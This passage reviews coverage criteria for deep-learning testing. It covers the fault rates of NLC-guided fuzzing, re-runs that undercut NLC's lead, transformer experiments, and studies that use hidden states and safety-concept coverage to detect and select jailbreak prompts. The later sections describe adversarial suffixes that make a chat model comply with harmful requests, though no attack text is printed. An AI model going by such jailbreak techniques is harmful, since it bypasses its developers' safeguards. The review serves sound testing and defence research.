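where $p(y\mid x)$ is the set of label probabilities that Inception gives image $x$, $p(y)$ is their average over all the images, and KL measures how far the first is from the second. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the labels vary. For two images, it is 2 if Inception is certain that one is a cat and the other a dog, and 1 if it gives both images a 50% chance of each.

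The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the activations that generated and real images produce inside Inception. With means $\mu_g$ and $\mu_r$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_r$,

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

For a single activation, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower FID means the images are more like real ones.

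For class spread, the researchers counted how many different labels the network's wrong answers included, and computed how evenly the answers were spread over them, with 1 as the maximum. These are their main results for ResNet50:

| Dataset | Guidance | Faults / outputs | Fault rate | IS | FID | Wrong labels | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 4,730 / 10,000 | 47% | 5.08 | 185.59 | 10 | 0.75 |
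| CIFAR-10 | NC | 1,063 / 1,817 | 59% | 4.65 | 176.57 | 10 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | TKNP | 5,983 / 9,380 | 64% | 5.30 | 170.19 | 10 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clusters | 37 / 52 | 71% | 2.55 | 358.93 | 10 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 87% | 5.61 | 167.87 | 10 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | Random | 6,448 / 10,000 | 64% | 8.05 | 131.85 | 595 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet | NC | 3,309 / 4,157 | 80% | 8.05 | 99.35 | 672 | 0.91 |
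| ImageNet | TKNP | 7,190 / 10,000 | 72% | 7.77 | 101.08 | 711 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | Clusters | 7,902 / 10,000 | 79% | 7.13 | 102.84 | 708 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet | NLC | 9,975 / 10,000 | nearly 100% | 8.14 | 98.87 | 732 | 0.88 |

NLC has the highest fault rate on both datasets by a large margin. On ImageNet, its lead in image quality is tiny, and its lead in class spread is partly due to its larger number of faults, since NC reached 672 wrong labels with a third as many.

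Yuan and colleagues explain that random changes to an image rarely push an inactive neuron over a threshold, so the counting criteria give the fuzzer little feedback. NLC is continuous, so it can respond to smaller changes.

### An uneven baseline

Random mutation lacked the coverage check used in NLC-guided fuzzing. It also skipped the validity check and had one attempt per round instead of up to 50.

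Random mutation skipped the validity check, which probably increased the number of faults it found by letting through heavier distortions. NLC's lead in faults is therefore more impressive than it looks. The missing check is also the most likely reason that random mutation has a worse FID on ImageNet (132) than the four criteria in the table (99 to 103), which all use the check. The FID comparison is therefore no evidence that NLC itself keeps images natural. A second baseline, random mutation with the validity check, would have separated the effect of the check from that of the coverage criterion.

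The extra attempts matter if effort is measured in runs of the network. NLC's 10,000 outputs on CIFAR-10 could have taken from 10,000 to 500,000 mutants. If the fuzzer tried more than 1.84 mutants per output on average, random mutation produced more faults per mutant tried (at 1.84, NLC's rate is 8,716 / 18,400 ≈ 47%).

Several criteria kept too few images for a useful comparison. On CIFAR-10, KMNC kept none, SNAC 8, NBC 10 and cluster coverage 52. FIDs are unreliable for such small sets. Inception's activation vectors usually have 2,048 entries, and 52 images are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size, so even 52 real photographs would get a high FID against a large set of real ones. It is also odd that KMNC kept no images, since noise alone had raised KMNC on the same network.

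Yuan and colleagues ran their test-suite experiments five times, but they don't mention repeats for the fuzzing or give any measure of variation between runs.

### Does the mutant still show its label?

When a fuzzer mutates a photograph of a cat and the network no longer classifies it as a cat, the fuzzer records a fault. But the network may be correct if the mutated image no longer looks like a cat. DeepHunter, an earlier fuzzer, tries to preserve an image's meaning for a human viewer when mutating it, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022). Harel-Canada and colleagues had already warned that increasing neuron coverage can make inputs less natural.

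The validity rule limits how much pixels can change, but this doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its meaning. If every pixel value in a photograph lies between 30 and 220, the rule would accept a blank grey square with the value 127 in its place, because no pixel would change by more than 97. The rule can also reject harmless changes, such as shifting a picture of a striped fence by one stripe. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) dropped strict pixel limits because such limits can exclude realistic changes in lighting or weather. Without them, an image can still lose its meaning, for example when heavy fog hides the object in it.

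Changes can also accumulate, because the published algorithm compares each mutant with the image it came from, which may itself be a mutant. Three valid steps could turn a black pixel white. If the program picks uniformly from the pool, the images from a run with 10,000 outputs are on average about 2.6 mutations away from a real photograph, compared with about one mutation for a run with 52 outputs. Criteria that accept more mutants therefore also accept mutants that are more heavily altered. Odena and Goodfellow offer an option that avoids this by limiting the difference between a mutant and the original image it descends from.

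Some seeds probably counted as faults before any mutation, because ResNet50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet test images, or about 240 in a random 1,000. Most descendants of those seeds would be misclassified too, so one mistake could appear in the results many times. Vekariya and colleagues start only from images that the network classifies correctly.

None of this explains why NLC produced more faults than random mutation, which used the same kind of seeds and also accumulated changes. However, the 9,975 faults are not all distinct, and some may not be errors at all. People could label a sample of the outputs to estimate how many are not errors.

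Other faults can be recognised without a label. For example, computing "not a number" is a fault whatever the image shows. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately badly written loss function (the formula for its error during training). The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the dataset caused a numerical failure. Their fuzzer, guided by cluster coverage, still quickly found images that made the network compute "not a number", and did so for several random initialisations. They also searched for inputs on which a network disagrees with a copy that stores its numbers less precisely.

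### A re-run with a different ranking

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, repeated the fuzzing with the same number of seeds, budget and validity rule. They used three networks and four datasets, and averaged five runs with different seeds. The table compares the faults and outputs they obtained for ResNet50 with the original ones.

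| Guidance | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, re-run | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 1,063 / 1,817 | 1,252 / 1,897 | 3,309 / 4,157 | 3,160 / 4,041 |
| KMNC | 0 / 0 | 5,157 / 9,889 | 0 / 0 | 6,877 / 10,000 |
| TKNP | 5,983 / 9,380 | 0 / 1 | 7,190 / 10,000 | 0 / 1 |
| Clusters | 37 / 52 | 55 / 84 | 7,902 / 10,000 | 7,824 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 5,010 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 | 6,651 / 9,980 |

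In Huang's re-run, NLC's fault rate fell from 87% to 50% on CIFAR-10 and from nearly 100% to 67% on ImageNet. These lower rates are close to those for random mutation in the original experiment. Huang's tables have no row for random mutation, so the re-run doesn't show whether NLC still beat it.

The results for NC and cluster coverage are nearly the same in both experiments, which suggests that the networks and mutations were comparable. The difference for NLC more likely comes from how each program computed or initialised the score. At least one result in the re-run is also suspicious, because TKNP found a single pattern on VGG16 with CIFAR-10, where Yuan's team had counted 10,000 patterns from 10,000 test images with the same k. The two implementations gave very different results for three of the five criteria in the table, so neither ranking is reliable.

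Across the re-run's 12 combinations of network and dataset, NLC found more faults than every older criterion in only two, both on CIFAR-10. Cluster coverage found more faults than NLC in all nine combinations on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, cluster coverage again kept very few images. NLC's faults also no longer had the widest spread across classes. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, they covered 717 labels, compared with 720 for cluster coverage and 750 for NBC. NLC took the least time per fault, under a second on every dataset. Causality-aware coverage did poorly, with 1,080 faults in 2,775 outputs for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

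The re-run was part of a test of Huang's method, NSGen, which describes in words the neurons that most influenced an answer and keeps a mutant if its description differs enough from that of its source image. NSGen found 21% to 61% more faults than NLC, which Huang and colleagues treat as the state of the art. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, it found under 4% more faults than cluster coverage (9,653 against 9,320). The descriptions include the labels that the network predicted, so a changed answer may itself make NSGen more likely to keep a mutant.

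### How much the choice of criterion matters

The fuzzing experiments by Vekariya and colleagues suggest that the choice of criterion affects running time more than results. They tested all 84 combinations of seven criteria, three ways of picking the next image and four datasets. NLC is not among the criteria they name, but some of the seven, like NLC, use a layer's activation vectors. One of these, latent space class dispersion, relies mainly on the average vector for each class.

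Retraining on the generated failures raised the networks' accuracy on other fuzzed images by 77.53 percentage points on average, while accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.37 points. The gains differed only modestly between criteria, but a campaign guided by class dispersion took about 128 minutes on average, while one guided by KMNC took more than two days.

If such different scores lead to similar gains, the mutations may account for most of the improvement. Every set-up used one of the seven criteria, so the experiment did not measure how well a fuzzer would do without coverage feedback. The fuzzer in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses neuron counting, keeping an input if it activates a neuron that no earlier input had activated.

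The share of seed photographs that led to any failure depended on the rule for picking images. It was only 7% with the rule from Odena and Goodfellow's fuzzer, which favours recently added images. It was 65% with DeepHunter's rule and 78% with a new rule that spreads the attempts more evenly. Many failures can therefore come from a few photographs.

### Guiding a search and measuring adequacy

Even if NLC's original lead had held up, it would show only that NLC is good at guiding a fuzzer. A fuzzer checks whether the latest mutant raised the score, so the score is useful if mutants that raise it are more likely than others to lead to faults. But a tester judging whether a suite is adequate needs a high score to imply that little remains untested.

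Some of NLC's defects as a measure are harmless or even helpful in a search. A fuzzing run processes its inputs in only one order, so order dependence doesn't matter within it. NLC also has no maximum, so the fuzzer never runs out of feedback. With NC, every kept image must activate at least one new neuron, and eventually there are no new neurons left to activate.

NLC also makes the search harder as it proceeds. For one neuron, adding an output $r$ standard deviations from the mean of $N$ earlier ones multiplies the variance by about $1+(r^2-1)/N$. Suppose the count starts with the 1,000 seeds and every kept mutant lies two standard deviations from the mean. By the time the pool reaches 11,000 images, the variance has grown by a factor of about 11³, or 1,331. The standard deviation, and therefore the distance from the mean that a new mutant must exceed, has grown by a factor of about 36.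 The fuzzer ends up searching for extreme activations, which often come with errors, as in the PGD suites.

The resulting score is a poor measure of adequacy. In the re-run, NLC ended at about 1.8 million for ResNet50 on ImageNet, whereas Yuan and colleagues had reported an increase of about 6,000 for the real test set. The two set-ups may differ, but it is hard to attribute a factor of 300 to that alone. If the score measured adequacy, distorted copies of 1,000 photographs would test the network far more thoroughly than the real test set does. Yet 1,000 random ImageNet photographs leave out about 360 of the 1,000 categories, and blurring or rotating the photographs does not add the missing categories.

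A criterion can be a good measure of a test set's adequacy and still be useless for guiding a fuzzer. For example, a checklist that requires one photograph from every category would show a tester exactly which categories are missing. But a mutation that works as intended leaves the category unchanged, so the fuzzer could not use the checklist to decide which mutants to keep.

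## Experiments on transformer language models

The only text network used to evaluate NLC was Yuan's LSTM. Most current language models are transformers, which are usually much larger, so results from image classifiers may not apply to them. Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on transformers. Two other groups studied coverage with jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a chatbot produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

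### Neurons, layers and memory

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention module, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. BERT has only an encoder, which processes a whole text at once. LLaMA has only a decoder, which generates text one token at a time, and T5 has both an encoder and a decoder.

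Ren and colleagues take neurons from four places in each block: the joined outputs of the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), the projection of those outputs, the feed-forward network's inner layer and its final output. Each neuron produces one activation per token, so the researchers average its activations over all the tokens in a text. This keeps the number of neurons the same for texts of any length but loses detail, as averaging an image channel over its positions does.

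The inner layers take up most of the memory NLC needs. LLaMA-7B has 32 blocks, each with 11,008 neurons in the inner layer and 4,096 in each of the other three places. A covariance matrix takes 485 megabytes for 11,008 neurons and 67 for 4,096, which adds up to about 22 gigabytes for the whole network. NC needs less than a megabyte. Ren's suites would also all score 0 in the inner layers on the determinant that Kim and colleagues prefer, because each suite has only 5,000 texts, fewer than the number of neurons in the layer.

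Storing the activations themselves takes even more space. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states of 8,000 queries. They left out KMNC, NBC and SNAC because finding each neuron's range over all the training data would take too long, and concluded that NLC is feasible only if it doesn't start from the training data. They also rejected causality-aware coverage, which takes hundreds of times as long as NC. Ren's team made causality-aware coverage practical by computing it on three layers.

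### Errors add little beyond noise

Ren's study covers models from BERT (110 million parameters) to LLaMA-7B (7 billion). The classification tasks are sorting news articles, judging sentiment, matching questions that mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The generation tasks are translation and summarisation.

The experiment on errors started with 5,000 correctly classified test texts, balanced across classes. The researchers made a noisy version of each text by changing characters or words without changing the model's answer, and an adversarial version that did change the answer. In one pair of questions, misspelling "How" as "Htow" had no effect, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" changed the answer. They then added either the noisy or the adversarial texts to the originals and compared the change in coverage. The two additions are the same size,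 so this is a fairer control than the one used by Yuan's team, which compared 1,000 perturbed images with 10,000 ordinary ones.

The table gives the change in each score. NC has a threshold of 0.75, KMNC has 100 sections, and NLC+ is the increase-only variant.

| Criterion | Decoder, noisy | Decoder, errors | Encoder, noisy | Encoder, errors | T5, noisy | T5, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
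| NC | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| KMNC | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| SNAC | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.209 |
| Causality-aware | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| NLC | −0.019 | −0.013 | −0.007 | −0.013 | −0.033 | −0.028 |
| NLC+ | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

Ren and colleagues report the extra coverage from errors as 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in the main text. Averaging all 33 pairs of changes in their results gives about 0.23 percentage points. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the noisy texts account for about 95% of the rise whichever figure is used.

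The average hides some differences between criteria. On decoder models, errors raised NC more than twice as much as noise did. Causality-aware coverage was the only criterion that errors raised significantly more than noise did, at the 0.01 level, on all three kinds of model. For NLC and NLC+, the difference between errors and noise was not significant on any kind of model, with p-values from 0.248 to 0.823. Ren's team attribute this to the order of the inputs, but that can explain only the NLC+ result, since plain NLC gives the same score in any order.

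The large rises in SNAC are close to what the number of texts alone would produce. Suppose each neuron's normal range comes from 5,000 ordinary texts and the test suite has 5,000 more from the same source. A neuron's highest activation is then equally likely to fall in either set, so SNAC should be about 50%. It was between 45% and 50%. With 10,000 test texts it should be about 67%, and it was between 62% and 70% after the adversarial texts were added. The baseline of 5,000 texts is an assumption, but if it is right, SNAC mostly reflects how many inputs were tested.

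Yuan's suspicion that NBC and SNAC respond more to perturbation than to error therefore holds for text too. NLC's success with adversarial images does not carry over to text. PGD examples scored 12 to 23 times as high as the ordinary test set, whereas adversarial texts lowered NLC in every case. PGD can adjust every pixel to increase the error, but a text attack has to change characters or words, which probably limits its ability to produce extreme activations. Averaging over tokens may dilute those activations further.

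### Noisy copies of a few texts

Ren's team adapted Yuan's ranked suites to test diversity. They used their 5,000 original texts and two sets of noisy copies of a small sample, one of the same size and one larger. (They define the sample as 10% of the originals but give its size as 100 texts in their explanation.) They expected the same order as Yuan's, with the larger noisy set between the other two.

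The criteria matched this order in 26 of 33 classification configurations, which is the figure in the abstract, and in 18 of 22 generation configurations. KMNC matched it in 14 of 15 cases, NLC+ in three of five and NLC in only one of five. The scores show why NLC failed:

| Model and task | NLC, originals | NLC, larger noisy set | NLC, smaller noisy set | KMNC, originals | KMNC, larger noisy set | KMNC, smaller noisy set |
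|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, classification | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.778 |
| BERT, classification | 0.193 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.859 |
| T5, classification | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.873 | 0.829 | 0.778 |
| LLaMA, generation | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.662 |
| T5, generation | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.083 | 0.741 | 0.698 | 0.652 |

NLC always gave the original texts the highest score by a wide margin. It departed from Yuan's order only by scoring the larger noisy set below the smaller one, and that part of the order is poorly justified. KMNC may have matched the order more often only because it tends to rise with the number of inputs. When the suites compared were the same size, NLC ranked the original texts above the noisy ones in all five cases, and KMNC did so in all 15. NC was the only criterion that failed this comparison, tying three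 times because it was at or near 100% for both suites.

On language models, NLC scored real inputs above noisy copies, as it had on image classifiers. KMNC's failure on image classifiers, where it ranked the real test set above the noisy set of equal size in only two of 21 cases, did not carry over. The kind of noise may explain the difference, since random pixel changes pushed neurons into new sections of their ranges and misspelled words apparently did so less. The scoring also differed, with Yuan's team measuring the increase over the training data's coverage and Ren's team scoring each suite by itself.

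NLC's success may be due more to the noise than to the lack of variety. On T5, adding noisy versions of all 5,000 original texts lowered NLC from 0.188 to 0.155. By the update formula, and ignoring any gap between the means, the noisy versions alone would score about 0.122. The set made from only a few texts also scored 0.122, so noise could account for the entire drop on T5. The same calculation for BERT leaves most of the drop unexplained, so variety probably matters there.

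Ren and colleagues also varied the number of original texts while keeping the suite size fixed. They found that coverage generally rose with the number of originals, but they show results for only one classification configuration and one generation configuration.

### One class or two

The class-balance experiment avoids the problem of ranking noisy sets. Ren's team took 2,500 texts from a single class and built two larger suites by adding 2,500 texts from either the same class or another class. In 30 of 33 configurations, the criteria gave the expected order, with the two-class suite highest and the original 2,500 texts lowest. The table shows how much each extension raised NLC and KMNC (with 100 sections).

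| Model | NLC, same class | NLC, other class | KMNC, same class | KMNC, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.013 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.074 |
| BERT | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.065 | 0.155 |
| T5 | 0.002 | 0.081 | 0.078 | 0.157 |

NLC and KMNC both rose more when the new texts came from another class, but NLC separated the two cases much better. On T5, adding texts of the same class hardly changed NLC, but it raised KMNC half as much as adding texts from the other class did. This fits NLC's formula, in which the distance between class means adds to the variance, and it agrees with what Yuan's team found for the image generator. It is the clearest evidence on transformers that scoring whole layers can distinguish a new class from more of the same class better than counting does.

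However, this is an easy test of class balance. If the texts came from the test sets, as the researchers' definitions state, only the sentiment and question-matching datasets have 5,000 texts in a single class, and both have just two classes. In that case, the experiment compared suites containing one class with suites containing both. The researchers had also fine-tuned the models to tell these classes apart, which should make the class means especially distinct.

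### Guiding the generation of texts

For the fuzzing experiment, Ren's team began with 1,000 test texts and generated 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. The fuzzer saved every mutant that changed the model's answer and put those that only raised coverage back in the queue for further mutation. They compared random mutation with mutation guided by NC, NBC, SNAC or all three. For translation and summarisation, they measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text.

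| Guidance | Adversarial texts per 10,000 | Fall in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 1,589 | 7.11% |
| NC | 1,604 | 7.56% |
| NBC | 1,815 | 7.94% |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 7.61% |
| All three | 2,045 | 10.65% |

The abstract gives the gain as 4.56%, but the introduction gives 3.35%. The results support 4.56, the difference between 20.45% and 15.89%. No pair of results gives 3.35, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. The gain is in percentage points and applies only to the three criteria combined. Together they found about 29% more adversarial texts than random mutation did, which is more than the researchers' word "slightly" suggests. NC's 15 extra texts could easily be due to chance.

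The researchers give no running time for random mutation, so it is unclear whether the gain from coverage guidance justifies the extra time. At its success rate, random mutation would need about 12,900 mutants to find 2,045 adversarial texts, so coverage guidance saves time only if it adds less time than generating and running 2,900 more mutants. The combined strategy took about 265 seconds on classification and more than two hours on generation.

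Ren's team chose NC, NBC and SNAC as guides because they take the least computation. Before the re-run, NLC's best result on images came from guiding a fuzzer, but it has not been tested as a guide on transformers.

### Jailbreak prompts and hidden states

Chatbot developers worry more about jailbreaks than about misclassified reviews. Zhou and colleagues first checked whether a model's internal states differ between ordinary and malicious prompts. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat 200 prompts of each of four kinds: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and similar requests with an adversarial suffix that makes the model comply. They then clustered the activation vectors from four of the model's 32 blocks.

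Ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed together throughout. Refused requests and attacks shared a cluster in an early block but had separated by the last one. This somewhat supports scoring the deepest layers, as NLC in effect does on image classifiers. The imbalance between layers probably carries over to language models too, because Zhou's team found that both the mean and the variance of neurons' maximum activations grow with depth.

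They also found clear differences in neuron coverage between ordinary and jailbreak queries, and built a detector from neuron activations that classified queries with 93.61% average accuracy. That is useful, but detecting whether a single prompt is an attack is a different task from judging a test suite. The clusters are also less impressive than they look, because every attack in that experiment came from one method that appends an optimised string to the request, and some of the separation may reflect the odd string itself.

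### Counting safety concepts instead of neurons

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that most neurons have little to do with safety, so coverage of all neurons is mostly noise when testing for harmful output. Their criteria instead measure coverage along a small number of directions in the model's activation space.

To find the directions, they collect 100 harmful prompts, balanced across categories, as a calibration set. They record each prompt's activation vector $h(x)$ at a middle layer, subtract the average vector $\mu_0$, and apply principal component analysis. This finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. They keep the top 64 directions $v_j$ and define a prompt's activation of concept $j$ as

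$$f_j(x)=v_j^{\mathsf T}\big(h(x)-\mu_0\big).$$

Each direction may combine thousands of neurons, so the objection that counting treats neurons separately does not apply. The researchers examined some of the directions and found that questions about making weapons score highest on one and questions about self-harm on another, so at least some directions have a recognisable meaning.

Six criteria then count what the test prompts reach. The researchers average each score over layers 15 to 18.

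| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Share of directions on which some prompt scores above 5.0 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Share of directions that are among the two strongest for some prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Share of ten sections per direction that the prompts reach |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Share of 32 clusters, computed from the calibration set, that the prompts fall into |
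| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of pairs of directions that both exceed 2.5 on one prompt |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of clusters with a prompt more than 8.0 from the centre |

The criteria in the top half of the table adapt NC, TKNC and KMNC from neurons to directions. All six criteria have a maximum of 100%, cannot fall when a tester adds prompts, and do not depend on prompt order, so they have the formal properties that Kim and colleagues found missing in NLC. However, they require choosing a set of thresholds, and the researchers propose a way to derive these from the calibration set.

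Principal component analysis determines a direction only up to its sign, so $v_j$ and $-v_j$ are equally valid. The definition counts only scores above a positive threshold, so reversing a direction could change the coverage. Wei and colleagues call the activation a magnitude, and taking absolute values would remove the dependence on sign, but it would also treat opposite ends of a direction as one concept.

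#### Which prompts raise the score

The researchers want coverage to rise when jailbreaks are added to a test suite, but not when paraphrases or harmless prompts are added. They extended a suite of harmful prompts in four ways, adding the same number of prompts each time, and measured coverage on three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the average percentage change in coverage on two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. "Older criteria" is the average of NC, TKNC, TKNP, cluster coverage and NLC.

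| Prompts added | SorryBench: RACC | SorryBench: older criteria | SorryBench: NLC | ORBench: RACC | ORBench: older criteria | ORBench: NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.82 | 8.75 | 0.75 | 11.02 | 7.90 | 0.07 |
| Paraphrases | 1.74 | 7.77 | −1.03 | 6.74 | 21.65 | 0.37 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76 | 21.56 | 8.45 | 2.68 | 43.26 | 10.11 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67 | 9.60 | 1.19 | 17.89 | 12.89 | 1.75 |

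RACC gives the desired order on both collections. The older criteria rise most when a tester adds harmless prompts, which Wei's team count as a failure. But a general measure of variety should behave this way, because ordinary questions are a new kind of input for a suite of harmful requests. RACC has an advantage because its calibration prompts come from the same collection as the test prompts. A tester could give the older criteria similar help by filtering out harmless prompts first.

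The average of the older criteria also makes NLC look worse than it is. Apart from the harmless prompts, NLC gives the desired order on SorryBench and nearly gives it on ORBench, although its changes are small. Much of the change in the average comes from criteria such as TKNP, which found only about five patterns in the original ORBench suites, so one more pattern raises TKNP by nearly 20%.

The evidence that successful jailbreaks raise RACC's coverage more than other harmful prompts is much weaker than the evidence that harmless prompts raise it less. Wei's team varied the thresholds on one model, Vicuna-7b, testing three settings of each criterion on each collection, for 36 cases in all. Harmless prompts raised coverage less than additional harmful prompts in 31 cases, and paraphrases did so in 27. Successful jailbreaks raised it more than additional harmful prompts in only four cases,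 although the researchers write that this trend holds across all the settings. A tester could reasonably use RACC to discard irrelevant prompts, but a higher score does not necessarily mean more successful attacks.

RACC also did better than the older criteria at selecting test prompts. From a pool in which half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless, the researchers selected batches by how much they raised coverage. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts in the first half of the batches were valid with RACC and 25% with the older criteria, while random selection would give about 50%. When the task was to find successful attacks among mostly failed ones, the older criteria did better than chance and RACC's lead was smaller. At the halfway point, RACC had selected 110 successful attacks, against 89 for the older criteria.

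#### Coverage of what the calibration set contains

With suites of 100 prompts, RACC's score rose by 21% when the number of harm categories increased from two to five, and by 52% when it increased to ten. The average of the older criteria hardly changed. This contrasts with Ren's result for class balance, probably because a chat model is not trained to separate harassment from weapons as a fine-tuned classifier is trained to separate positive from negative reviews.

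The score also depends on which harms the calibration set includes. When the researchers calibrated on two categories and tested on two others, coverage was 25% lower than when the categories matched. This is evidence, as they argue, that RACC measures specific concepts. But it also means that if a developer leaves a category out of calibration, tests of that category raise the score little, and the developer gets no warning that it is missing. The developers of the driving network who left out night photographs would have the same problem if they chose the calibration images themselves.

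Even within its own categories, the measure can give a high score to the wrong prompt. In a case study on ORBench, the prompt that raised pairwise concept coverage most was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions at once, covering 276 pairs.
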